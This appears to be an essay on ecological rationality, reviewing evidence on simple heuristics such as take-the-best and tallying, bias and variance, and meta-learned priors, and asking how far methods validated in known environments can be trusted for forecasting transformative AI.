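# Ecological rationality and reliable reasoning in environments without precedent

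## What ecological rationality claims

Ecological rationality is a view in psychology about what makes reasoning good. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues developed it from the 1990s on, largely at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) began with the problem of how people can be rational with limited knowledge and little time. They answered that judging whether a way of reasoning is rational requires looking at both the reasoning and the environment in which people use it, because the same rule can work well in one environment and badly in another.

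If a method is reliable only relative to an environment, what reason is there to trust any method in an environment nobody has encountered? Most of the evidence for particular methods comes from cases where researchers could look up the right answers, such as city populations, tennis results and bank failures. People who have to plan for very advanced AI have no such answers to check their methods against.

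### Catching a ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket could in principle work out where a high ball will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. A much easier method is to wait until the ball is high in the air, look at it, start running, and adjust one's speed so that the angle of gaze stays the same. Psychologists call this the gaze heuristic.

Geometry explains why it works. Suppose the ball is at height h above the fielder's eyes and at horizontal distance d. The angle of gaze α then satisfies tan α = h/d, so d = h/tan α. If the fielder keeps α fixed, d must shrink in proportion to h, reaching zero when the ball comes down to eye level (h = 0). The fielder is then standing where the ball lands, without having known in advance where that would be.

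*Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) defines a heuristic as a rule for inference or choice that ignores part of the available information. The fielder, for example, ignores spin, wind and speed. A cue is an observable feature that someone uses to infer something unknown, and the fielder's only cue is the angle. The environment is the set of cases the fielder meets, together with the relations between cues and outcomes in those cases. Here the cases are high balls on their way down in the open, and a constant angle goes with a catch. Feedback is information about whether earlier judgements were right, which the fielder gets within seconds, hundreds of times a season.

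The rule does not work while the ball is still climbing, because keeping the angle constant would make the fielder back away from a ball that may drop in front of him. It is also useless in fog, even on an ordinary pitch. But its derivation does not involve gravity, so it should work on the Moon, where it has never been tested. A method can therefore suit a place where it is untested, provided that someone knows why it works and can check that those reasons hold there.

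It is unclear how far such cases generalise. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Hertwig and colleagues quote, objected that heuristics will go wrong where other agents compete and respond: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Unlike a ball, a liar can adapt to the method used to catch them.

### Simon, Brunswik, Savage and Knight

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for reasoning under limits of information, time and computing power. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computational capacity of the actor, because neither explains behaviour alone. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, describe three readings of Simon's idea. Some economists treat bounds as costs to include in an optimisation problem. A car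 buyer, for example, stops searching once further search costs more than it brings. Todd and Gigerenzer object that this buyer would have to foresee what further search would find. Many psychologists read bounded rationality as a catalogue of human errors, and Simon's early writing gives them some support. Todd and Gigerenzer prefer a reading in which the limits of the mind fit the structure of the world, so that a simple mind can do well by relying on regularities in its environment.

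Organ donation shows how minds and environments together shape behavior. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer report that 28% of Americans become potential donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. They explain the gap with one heuristic that people in both countries seem to use: stick with the default if there is one. Most US states require people to opt in, while France requires them to opt out, so studying only the minds of the two populations would not explain the gap.

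Mind and environment are not as separate as the metaphor suggests. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon warned that part of the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. A fielder's top running speed, for example, is a fact about his body, but he has to take it as given when choosing a method, just as he does the weather.

The programme took its account of cues from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. Brunswik held that people never have direct access to what they want to know. They infer it from cues that vary in reliability, depending on the surroundings. He also thought that psychologists should study achievement, meaning whether people get the task done. Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, illustrate this with stairs. Brunswik cared whether people manage to climb them, regardless of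 what they know about climbing. Brunswik also asked experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that laboratory tasks resemble those outside.

Kenneth Hammond and colleagues later turned Brunswik's picture, the lens model, into correlations. Suppose that the truth and a person's judgement are each a weighted sum of the same cues plus some noise. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated, the correlation between judgement and truth is

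r = G × R_e × R_s

where R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth in that environment, R_s how consistently the person applies her own weights, and G how closely her weights match the environment's. With R_e at 0.6, a judge who is perfect in the other two respects still reaches only 0.6. And if the world changes so that the old cues point elsewhere, G falls although she is doing exactly what she did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a linear environment is a strong assumption, so the formula is better as a way of thinking than as a measuring device.

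None of this trouble arises in what the statistician Leonard Savage called in 1954 a "small world", where the decision maker can list every state the world might be in and every consequence of every act. His example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg make six outcomes, which are easy to list. Savage built the modern theory of subjective expected utility for such cases and thought it beyond anyone's power to plan a picnic that way. He had doubts about applying the theory even to well-defined problems. In a draft quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory in full, even if the computing cost more than the prize.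 Chess is an intermediate case. Its rules fix every possible position, but Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out that no computer or person can find the optimal sequence of moves.

The economist Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the probabilities, either from the set-up, as with dice, or from long records. Knight's example was a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and can enter the loss as a cost of business. Under uncertainty, people have no such rate to rely on, because the case is too unlike others to be grouped with them. A founder deciding whether to launch a new kind of company faces this kind of uncertainty.

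Knight and Savage described different gaps in knowledge. A person may know every possible outcome but not the probabilities, as in a race between two unknown horses. Not knowing all the possible outcomes is worse, because an event that nobody has thought of gets no probability at all. Gigerenzer and his colleagues are mostly interested in situations with one or both gaps, which they consider normal outside games of chance.

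### The definition

Henry Brighton and Todd put the view into a single sentence in the chapter *Situating Rationality* (2008), which Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, uses as the standard statement. A mechanism M is ecologically rational in environment E, compared with another mechanism M′, when M outperforms M′ on some criterion. In symbols, with S for the score on criterion c:

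S(M, E, c) > S(M′, E, c)

There are four blanks to fill in, and a sentence like "trusting your gut is ecologically rational" fills in only one.

The definition is comparative, so a method can be ecologically rational without being reliable, which means being right most of the time. If one method picks the right option of two in 52% of cases and its rival in 51%, the first is ecologically rational compared with the second, though it is barely better than chance. In a strange environment every available method may be poor, and one will still do better than the rest. How much the comparison shows also depends on the rival. Todd and Gigerenzer cite the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players predicts that the familiar one will win. The collective recognition of novices was right on 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, against 69% for the experts'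 ratings. The result is striking because experts are a serious rival, but the difference is small, since three percentage points amount to about four matches in a men's draw of at most 127.

The definition also makes each claim specific to an environment. Recognition works at Wimbledon because people talk about winners, so fame and winning are correlated. That correlation can disappear where people have heard of something for another reason. Most people know the name Chernobyl, for example, but few of them take this as a sign that it is a large city. Take-the-best, which decides by the most valid cue that separates two options, and tallying, which counts cues with equal weights, also depend on the environment. Each outperforms other strategies in some environments and does worse in others.

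Finally, researchers have to choose a criterion for judging methods. They mostly use accuracy, but Dusi also mentions speed and frugality, meaning how few pieces of information a method needs. The choice can change which method looks best. Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig tested ten strategies against one another in simulated one-shot games across 969 environments. They scored each strategy against all opponents taken as equally likely, against the worst possible opponent, and across many mixtures of opponents. A strategy with a high average score can do very badly against the worst opponent. For a decision that people make once and cannot take back, average accuracy may well be the wrong criterion.

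Other writers use the term differently. Gigerenzer has defined ecological rationality as a field that studies how strategies exploit the structure of information in the environment. The economist Vernon Smith, as Dekker and Remic show, applies the term to markets and norms that produce sensible results without the people involved planning them. Rich, in *New Philosophical Underpinnings for Ecological Rationality*, describes it as the degree to which a process can be expected to perform well given the environment of its use. The word "expected" matters for untried environments because it allows a judgement in advance, though whoever makes that judgement must still justify the expectation. On Brighton and Todd's wording, M either outperforms M′ in E or it does not, and there is no performance to measure until someone has encountered E.

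Annika Wallin and Peter Gärdenfors argued early on, in *Smart people who make simple heuristics work*, that the core of ecological rationality lies in the abilities by which people choose a heuristic and learn which cues are relevant. Todd and Gigerenzer concede that how people work out which environment they are in remains an open question. That is a large concession if the theory is to be applied to unfamiliar environments, where recognising the environment is the hard part.

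### Coherence and bias

The older tradition judges reasoning by coherence, that is, by whether beliefs and choices obey the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. Expected utility theory tells an agent to value an option by the sum

V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

in which each consequence xᵢ has a probability pᵢ and a utility u(xᵢ). An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 comes to €5, if utility is simply money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as ranking all options without going in circles, chooses as if maximising a sum of this kind.

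Coherence applies in every environment, an advantage that Gigerenzer's side tends to understate. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, anyone can see the mistake without local data, and a bookmaker could sell her bets that lose money either way. But coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. A forecaster in the Sahara who gives rain a 90% chance every morning, and dry weather 10%, is coherent. The formula for V also needs a list of consequences and a probability for each, which people lack outside a small world. In an environment without precedent, coherence can therefore rule out some sets of beliefs but cannot pick a good one from those left over.

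In their heuristics-and-biases programme, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the coherence rules as the standard for judging people's reasoning. They found that people replace hard questions with easier ones and make systematic errors. In the famous case, they described Linda as a bright and politically active philosophy graduate. Most participants thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

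Gigerenzer and his colleagues have replied that some of these errors come from the experiments. Their best example is overconfidence, which disappeared when Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting drew their quiz questions at random from an environment instead of selecting them. Todd and Gigerenzer report that a later review of more than a hundred studies confirmed this result. This is strong evidence about overconfidence in quizzes, but it does not make the Linda answer logically correct, although psychologists still argue over what participants took "probable" to mean.

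Ecological rationality and the heuristics-and-biases program agree more than their disputes suggest. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1973 that the ease with which examples come to mind is an ecologically valid cue to how frequent something is, and Todd and Gigerenzer accept that people make errors when they use a heuristic in the wrong environment. Kahneman and Tversky's work can therefore be read as a record of what happens when people use good rules in environments that don't suit them. This makes it more relevant to a new environment, where any rule may not fit and nobody has yet checked which answers are right.

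### Transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI, however it works, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is a natural candidate for an environment without precedent. Those two revolutions are the only past changes of that size, and in neither did the new technology do the reasoning. Nobody can list the possible states and consequences, as Savage's cook could, or estimate probabilities from a steady share of past cases, as with Knight's burst bottles. AI systems, and the firms and governments that use them, may also respond to the methods people adopt to predict or control them, more like Sterelny's liar than his ball. Feedback on the largest questions could arrive years late, or too late to use. Whether the environment would lack precedent is open to dispute, since courts, markets and power grids would presumably carry over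 in some form, and today's AI systems already provide some record. Gigerenzer and Todd built their theory on heuristics for subjects such as cities and tennis players, so applying their definition to transformative AI extends it beyond what they claimed. In the terms of that definition, there are no cases from E yet in which M could beat M′. An argument for M therefore has to rest on why the method works and whether the conditions it needs will hold, as it would for the fielder on the Moon.

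## Measuring how well a heuristic fits a known environment

The populations of German cities are known, so they are good for testing methods of guessing which of two cities has more inhabitants. A researcher takes a list of objects with known values, has several methods judge which object in each pair ranks higher, and counts how often each method is right. This count is the score S in Brighton and Todd's definition.

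### Take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding

Take-the-best compares two options on cues that have two values: 1 if the cue points to a high value on the thing to be inferred, and 0 if it does not. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it down into three rules:

1. Search: go through the cues in order of their validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
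3. Decision: choose the option that has a 1 on that cue.

Cue validity is the share of correct inferences among the cases in which the cue tells the two options apart. With R for the number of right inferences and W for the number of wrong ones,

v = R / (R + W)

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, give an example with five comparisons and three cues. One cue separates the options in four comparisons and points to the right one three times, so its validity is 3/4. Another separates the options in all five and is right four times, for a validity of 4/5. The last separates them in three and is right once, for a validity of 1/3, so it would be more accurate if reversed. Take-the-best starts with the 4/5 cue, never uses another, and gets four of the five comparisons right.

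Validity does not measure how often a cue is useful. Being the national capital is a perfect cue to size among German cities, since Berlin is the largest, but in a list of 83 cities it separates only the 82 pairs that include Berlin, out of 3,403. Validity also does not reflect overlap between cues. If cities with a university nearly always have a big football club too, the club adds little once the university is known, yet its validity may be just as high. Parpart and colleagues show that for a cue with validity v, 2v − 1 is exactly the weight it would get in a regression that contained no other cue.

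Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. It requires only the direction of each cue, not an order. The direction is whether a 1 counts for or against a high value, and getting it wrong can reduce accuracy. In the five comparisons above, tallying gets three right if a 1 on the weakest cue counts for a high value and four right if it counts against.

Weighted adding uses everything. It gives each cue a weight and each option the score

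score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where xᵢ is the option's value on cue i, and it picks the option with the higher score. The usual way to find the weights is multiple linear regression, which chooses them so as to make the squared error on the training cases as small as possible and takes the correlations between cues into account.

### When one cue outweighs the rest

Suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Option A has only the first cue, and option B has the other three. A scores 8 and B scores 7, so weighted adding picks A. Take-the-best also picks A, but tallying picks B because it has three cues to A's one. Weighted adding and take-the-best agree on every pair of options with these weights, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it.

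With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two strategies no longer always agree. If A has only the first cue and B has the second and third, A scores 4 and B scores 5. Weighted adding picks B, while take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks A.

Psychologists call weights like 8, 4, 2, 1 noncompensatory, because the later cues together cannot make up for an earlier one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general result. If the cues have the same order by validity as by weight, and no weight is smaller than the sum of those after it, take-the-best and weighted adding make the same inferences. (When a weight exactly equals that sum, as in 3, 2, 1, weighted adding can end in a tie that take-the-best would not have.)

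An environment can violate this condition without making take-the-best much less accurate. Four cues with two values each allow 16 different profiles and 120 pairs of profiles. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, take-the-best and weighted adding make opposite choices in just 3 of those pairs, and weighted adding ties in 5 more. The effect on accuracy depends on how often such pairs occur. If options that are strong on the first cue tend to be weak on the second and third, the 3 pairs with opposite choices could make up a large share of the cases someone meets.

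Agreement with a weighted rule is also worth no more than the weighted rule itself. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Martignon found a condition that concerns the truth directly. It requires the cues to be independent of one another for any given outcome, and it works with the odds o = v / (1 − v). Take-the-best is then optimal if, for every cue i,

log oᵢ > Σ log oₖ (summing over all later cues k)

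or, in other words, if the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all the cues after it. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.5. Since 9 is more than 3.5, nothing should overrule the best cue. Validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 give odds of 4, 3 and 2.33. Here the product of the last two is 7, so two lesser cues that agree with each other should overrule the best one.

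Both results assume that a person already knows the validities. Someone who has to estimate them from a few cases may get the order wrong, and theorems about the true order don't show how much accuracy they would lose as a result.

### Twenty data sets

The first surprising result in this line of work came in the 1970s, before take-the-best, when Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. Distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes that this was impossible. The early demonstrations had a flaw, since regression had to predict cases outside the data used to fit it and equal weighting did not.

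Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which of two houses sold for more, and which of two mammals sleeps longer. According to *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, by Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, the researchers split each data set in half, estimated every method's weights, validities or directions on one half, and applied the methods to all pairs in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times. This is cross-validation, an out-of-sample test in which the test cases are new to the method but drawn at random from the same population as the training cases.

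The percentages of correct inferences on the test halves, averaged over the data sets, were as follows.

| Method | Cues reduced to two values | Cues with their original values |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 65 | – |
| Multiple regression | 68 | 76 |
| Tallying | 69 | – |
| Take-the-best | 71 | 76 |
| Naive Bayes | 73 | – |

Guessing would score 50. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for tallying and regression. Regression fit the training halves very well but lost that advantage on the test halves. Gigerenzer's group had expected their heuristic to be slightly less accurate because of its simplicity. When they asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the usual guess was that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 points below regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

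These figures support take-the-best less strongly than the usual summary of them suggests. Naive Bayes, which combines all the cues as if they were independent, scored two points higher. Take-the-best's lead over regression also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. They had split each continuous cue at its median, so a slightly large house and an enormous one both counted as large. Without that split, regression gained eight points and take-the-best five, and the two tied. Two houses seldom have exactly the same floor area, so take-the-best with the original values must settle nearly every pair on a single cue. Matching regression that way is still remarkable, but it doesn't show that using less information improves accuracy.

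Knowing which cues are best contributes only 6 of the 21 points by which take-the-best beats guessing. Minimalist, which looks at the cues in random order, gets the other 15, for an accuracy of 65%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested take-the-best on 19 of the data sets with training sets of two to ten objects, repeating each simulation 5,000 times. With seven objects to learn from and the original cue values, it reached 74%, close to the 76% it reached after seeing half of all objects. Its accuracy in these runs was only weakly correlated with how well it had recovered the true order of the cues, never above 0.2. The correlation with getting the cues' directions right was 0.6 to 0.7 when there were only two objects to learn from. Directions are also easy to learn. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%.

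People may not even need the two objects. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked participants for their intuitions about cue directions in ten of the environments, such as whether cities with more unemployment tend to have more homelessness. In most of those environments, take-the-best with these intuitions did about as well as one would expect after learning cue orders from half the objects. So a general understanding of how things work can supply some of the information a heuristic requires, without any record of past cases. But intuitions about direction can also be wrong. In an experiment by Loren and Jean Chapman, students saw a positive link between homosexuality and people's readings of ink blots when the link in the material was negative.

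### The German cities again

Linear regression assumes that cues combine linearly, so it is not the most demanding comparison for take-the-best. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) therefore compared take-the-best with methods that don't make this assumption: a three-layer neural network, two models that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. The task was to pick the larger of two German cities using nine cues, such as whether a city has a football team or is a state capital. Pairing each of the 83 cities with every other, in both orders, gave 6,806 comparisons.

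When the methods trained on up to 40% of the material, take-the-best matched or beat all the others, but it fell behind with more training. Chater and colleagues concluded that take-the-best performed well, but that its performance was not a strong reason to prefer it to the alternatives as an account of how people think.

They had, however, scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including the ones it had trained on. This favours methods that memorise their training cases, more so as the training set grows. Brighton repeated the contest in 2006 with cross-validation, scoring the methods only on comparisons they had not seen, and take-the-best performed best at every size of training set. It also beat CART, another program for building decision trees, and Brighton found much the same pattern across 20 data sets. The methods and the cities were the same, so the reversal came from the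 change in scoring, which a casual reader of either paper could easily miss.

The cues in the city data are far from independent, with correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.54. Take-the-best ignores these correlations. The other methods try to learn how the cues depend on each other, and they perform worse because of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a variant of take-the-best, known as the greedy version, that differs only in ranking cues by conditional validity. After choosing the first cue, it recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and it repeats this for each later cue. The greedy version takes more computation and uses more of the information in the data, but on the cities it did no better than the complicated methods.

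### Bias and variance

Statistics has a standard explanation of how extra information can reduce accuracy. Suppose the right answer is 14. One method always answers 12, whatever data it gets. Another is right on average, but its answers vary from sample to sample with a variance of 9. The expected squared error is (14 − 12)² = 4 for the first method and 9 for the second, so someone who has only one sample should prefer the first.

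In general,

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If a method is fitted to every possible sample of a given size, its bias is the gap between the average of the fitted answers and the truth, and its variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Expected squared error is exactly the sum of squared bias, variance and noise. For choices that are simply right or wrong, the same three parts contribute to error but combine in a more complicated way.

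Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 observations. Curves of higher degree can bend more often, so they matched the 30 observations more closely. But curves of degree 4 predicted new observations best, and the error rose at lower and higher degrees. A curve of degree 12 can bend enough to follow a few cold days in the sample that don't help predict temperatures for the rest of the year.

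Calculating the bias requires the true temperature curve, which nobody knows for London. So they also invented a place whose true temperatures follow a curve of degree 3, and took noisy samples from it. Fitted curves of degree 1 and 2 are biased there because they cannot take the right shape however much data they get, while those of degree 3 and above are unbiased. But the degree-2 curve still predicted better than the degree-10 curve, because the degree-10 curve had much higher variance.

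The same reasoning applies to take-the-best. Nearly all its rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can give, so it can beat them only because its answers vary less from sample to sample, not because it has less bias. That advantage should be greatest when data are scarce or noisy, and shrink as data accumulate. The same seems true of tallying. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found in 1975 that equal weights do well when the cues predict the outcome only moderately (an R² of 0.5 or less), when there are ten or fewer objects per cue, and when the cues are correlated.

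Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation in two artificial environments, and their own heuristic, take-the-best, lost in one of them. In that environment, the cues are the digits of a binary number and the task is to infer the number. With three cues, the objects run from 000 to 111 and the weights are 4, 2 and 1. These weights meet the noncompensatory condition, so take-the-best would never make a mistake if it used the right cue order. But when take-the-best and its greedy version had to learn the order from samples, the greedy version did better.

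Differences in cue validity may explain this. The three cues have validities of 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and further digits would have validities of 0.5625 and so on towards 0.5. The later cues are so close together that a small sample will often put them in the wrong order. The gaps stay wide for the greedy version because, among pairs that agree on all the earlier digits, the next digit is always right and the one after it is right only three times in four.

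In the other environment, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman, each object has a 1 on every cue that the object below it does, plus one more. With five objects, the lowest has a 1 on one cue and the highest has a 1 on all five. Any cue that separates two objects is right, so the order of the cues does not matter, and take-the-best beat the greedy version. Suppose the sample contains the lowest, middle and highest objects. Two cues each separate the highest object from the other two, but in the full set one of them also separates the second-highest object from the middle one. Take-the-best gives both cues a validity of 1 and keeps both. The greedy version uses one of them, which leaves a single pair undecided. The other cue does not separate that pair, so the greedy version has no estimate of its validity. If the second-highest object appears later, the greedy version may already have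 dropped the one cue needed to compare it with another object.

In both environments, almost all of the difference came from variance. A proof about when take-the-best is free of bias can therefore be correct and still not predict where it will win. The noncompensatory condition holds perfectly in the environment where take-the-best lost, so nobody could have used it to predict the outcome.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

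Ordinary regression is the most data-hungry way to set weights, and tallying ignores the data altogether once the directions are known. Parpart and colleagues asked in 2018 what lies between them. They started from ridge regression, a standard technique that picks the weights w by minimising

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y stands for the outcomes and X for the cue values. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training cases, and the second penalises large weights. With θ = 0 the result is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights shrink towards zero.

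In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to a prior, which is a belief about the weights held before seeing the data and then revised by the data. This prior is a bell curve of width η around zero, with θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The narrower the curve, the more data it takes to shift the belief. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known in advance, which leaves half of the bell curve, and then let η go to zero. In the limit the data no longer have any influence, and every weight has the same expected size, the average of the half-curve, which is about 0.8η. The model then gives every cue equal weight and adds them up, which is tallying.

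Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses information in the data about links between cues but does not affect each cue's own link to the outcome. As that prior becomes infinitely strong, only the cue validities remain from the data. If the choice then follows the strongest single cue, the result is take-the-best.

Each heuristic is therefore at one end of a scale, with regression at the other. To find where on the scale predictions are best, Parpart and colleagues ran the first model on the 20 data sets from the 1999 study, with training sets of 10, 20 and (where the data allowed) 115 pairs. The best predictions came from between the two ends in every data set and at every training size. The model for take-the-best also predicted best between the ends in all 20 data sets. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best policy, because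 someone with the right prior can always do better by using the information but giving it less weight.

This leaves "less is more" standing only in the comparison with ordinary regression, which heuristics do beat when there is little to learn from. Parpart and colleagues reproduce this result. With 22 houses and ten cues, take-the-best predicted which house was more expensive better than regression did after 20 training pairs, but worse after 100. They divided up the pairs and not the houses, so after 100 pairs practically every house in the test had already appeared in training, which may have helped regression. When the model was given the directions of the cues, even ordinary regression beat tallying. This fits what Katsikopoulos and colleagues found about directions, since much of regression's poor performance with small samples seems to come from getting them wrong.

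The stronger claim, that a mind could not improve on a heuristic even if information and computing were free, does not hold, but the argument against it relies on having the right prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength by trying the full range and comparing test scores. This shows that a better setting exists, but not that a reasoner would have found it beforehand. A reasoner with plenty of known outcomes can set some aside and tune the prior on those. Otherwise, choosing a prior of medium strength is a bet on the environment, as choosing a heuristic is. The Bayesian result does make the bet easier to describe, because it shows that someone who relies on tallying is assuming the cues all matter about equally.

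The result also supports an argument Chater and colleagues made fifteen years earlier, that ecological success cannot replace the classical norms of probability because those norms are needed to explain why a simple method succeeds. Similarly, a bird's wing may come close to the best aerodynamic design even though the bird has calculated nothing, but aerodynamics is still needed to explain why the wing works.

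### Priors from natural tasks

If heuristics work because they contain good assumptions about the environment, it would help to know what ordinary environments are like. Twenty data sets give only limited evidence of this. Newer research tries to generate many tasks and derive the method that suits them, so that nobody has to design heuristics by hand. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a computational model of how people might discover different heuristics.

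Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text, to make up everyday problems and generate data for them. The problems included predicting people's weight from the calories they eat and judging whether a food is healthy from its salt, fat and protein. This gave about 10,000 tasks for each area of study. They compared the tasks with real datasets and found similar statistics. About 75% of the made-up relationships between two quantities were straight lines, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines sloped upwards from near zero. In the categorization tasks, the correct category usually depended mostly on a few features.

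They then trained a neural network on these tasks by meta-learning, which means training it on many problems until it can learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights. They call the result ERMI, for Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference. Like people, it learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and straight lines more easily than cycles. In one experiment, participants had drawn the curve they thought lay behind the points in each of 24 scatter plots. ERMI's curves were closer to theirs than those of a similar network trained on assumptions that researchers had written by hand. Its mean squared error was 0.017 against 0.026 within the range of the points, and 0.022 against 0.042 beyond it. Jagadish and colleagues report that, across 15 experiments on learning and decision making, ERMI predicted people's choices better than several established models.

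The statistics of the tasks are at least as relevant to fit as the predictions are. Environments where a few features provide most of the predictive information should suit a rule that looks at a few cues and stops, although Jagadish and colleagues do not draw that conclusion about take-the-best. The experiments measure how closely the network resembles people, and people could resemble a network adapted to everyday tasks yet still be wrong about the task in front of them. The method may also be circular. The language model learned from text that people wrote, so its invented tasks may reflect human expectations about the world as well as facts about it, and a network trained on them would then resemble people for the wrong reason. The comparison with real data reduces this worry but does not remove it, because people also chose which data to collect.

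A prior has the most influence where a learner has no data, as another experiment with ERMI shows. Participants learned a straight-line relationship for inputs between 30 and 70, then estimated values below and above that range. Like the participants, the network tended to answer too low outside the range, because its estimates were biased towards lines that start from zero. Those estimates depend on what was common in earlier tasks, which the new range may or may not resemble.

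### What a score refers to

Take-the-best is right 71% of the time when every cue is split at its median, and changing that one detail adds five points. Accuracy is also only one criterion for comparing methods. Naive Bayes is two points more accurate, but someone who has to pay for each piece of information may well prefer take-the-best because it can stop after two or three cues.

Sample size belongs in the claim as well, although Brighton and Todd's definition has no place for it. Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that no single number describes how a heuristic performs in an environment, and that one needs the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training. Two such curves can cross, as they did for the house prices. With n for the number of training cases, the definition would have to read

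S(M, E, n, c) > S(M′, E, n, c)

and a method could be ecologically rational for a newcomer to an environment and a poor choice for an old hand.

The population of cases is the easiest part to overlook. The 20 data sets were not a random sample of the decisions people face. Ten came from a regression textbook, which probably didn't favour the heuristics, but the average over all 20 still depends on which data researchers had available. Brunswik advised researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, which is hard to do when nobody has a list of situations to sample from.

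Cross-validation draws its training and test cases from the same data set. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, distinguish this from a stricter test, in which researchers estimate a model's parameters under one design and then check its predictions under a new one. A rule that does well in cross-validation on 22 houses has been shown to work on other houses from the same list, but no number of random splits of that list can show whether it would still pick the more expensive house in another country or after a property crash.

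## Deciding whether an environment is new and what past success still supports

A housing market after a crash is a new environment if we describe it by its prices, but it may be the same one as before if we describe it as a place where larger houses cost more than smaller ones. Brighton and Todd's definition refers to an environment but gives no rule for how finely to describe it. Until we choose a level of detail, we can't say whether a method has a record in "this" environment.

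### One technology, several reference classes

The number of precedents for transformative AI depends on the description in the same way. It has none if it is described as a technology that does most of the research for its own next version, and two if it is described as a change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It may also be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and makes other inventions possible. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of these in 2005, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Described simply as software, it has millions of precedents. All these descriptions could be true of one system, but each gives a forecaster a different estimate of how fast it will spread.

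Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequencies. A life insurer can count a customer as a woman of 60, as a smoker of 60, or as a smoker of 60 who climbs mountains. A narrower class resembles her more closely but contains fewer people to count. Wesley Salmon proposed in the 1970s using the broadest class that no relevant feature divides further. If smokers die younger, the insurer should separate them from the rest, but it need not separate left-handed people. This advice is sensible for someone who already knows which features are relevant, but people disagree about which features are relevant to AI.

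The theory of knowledge has a similar problem. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually yields true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman asked which process that is. Someone who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside has used his eyes, used them in good light, and classified a tree by the shape of its leaves. Each of these types of process has its own success rate, so we can't use reliabilism to judge the belief until someone picks one. Conee and Feldman argued that no proposed solution met all three of their requirements: that it be principled, that it sort beliefs into justified and unjustified in a defensible way, and that it remain true to the idea that reliability is what counts.

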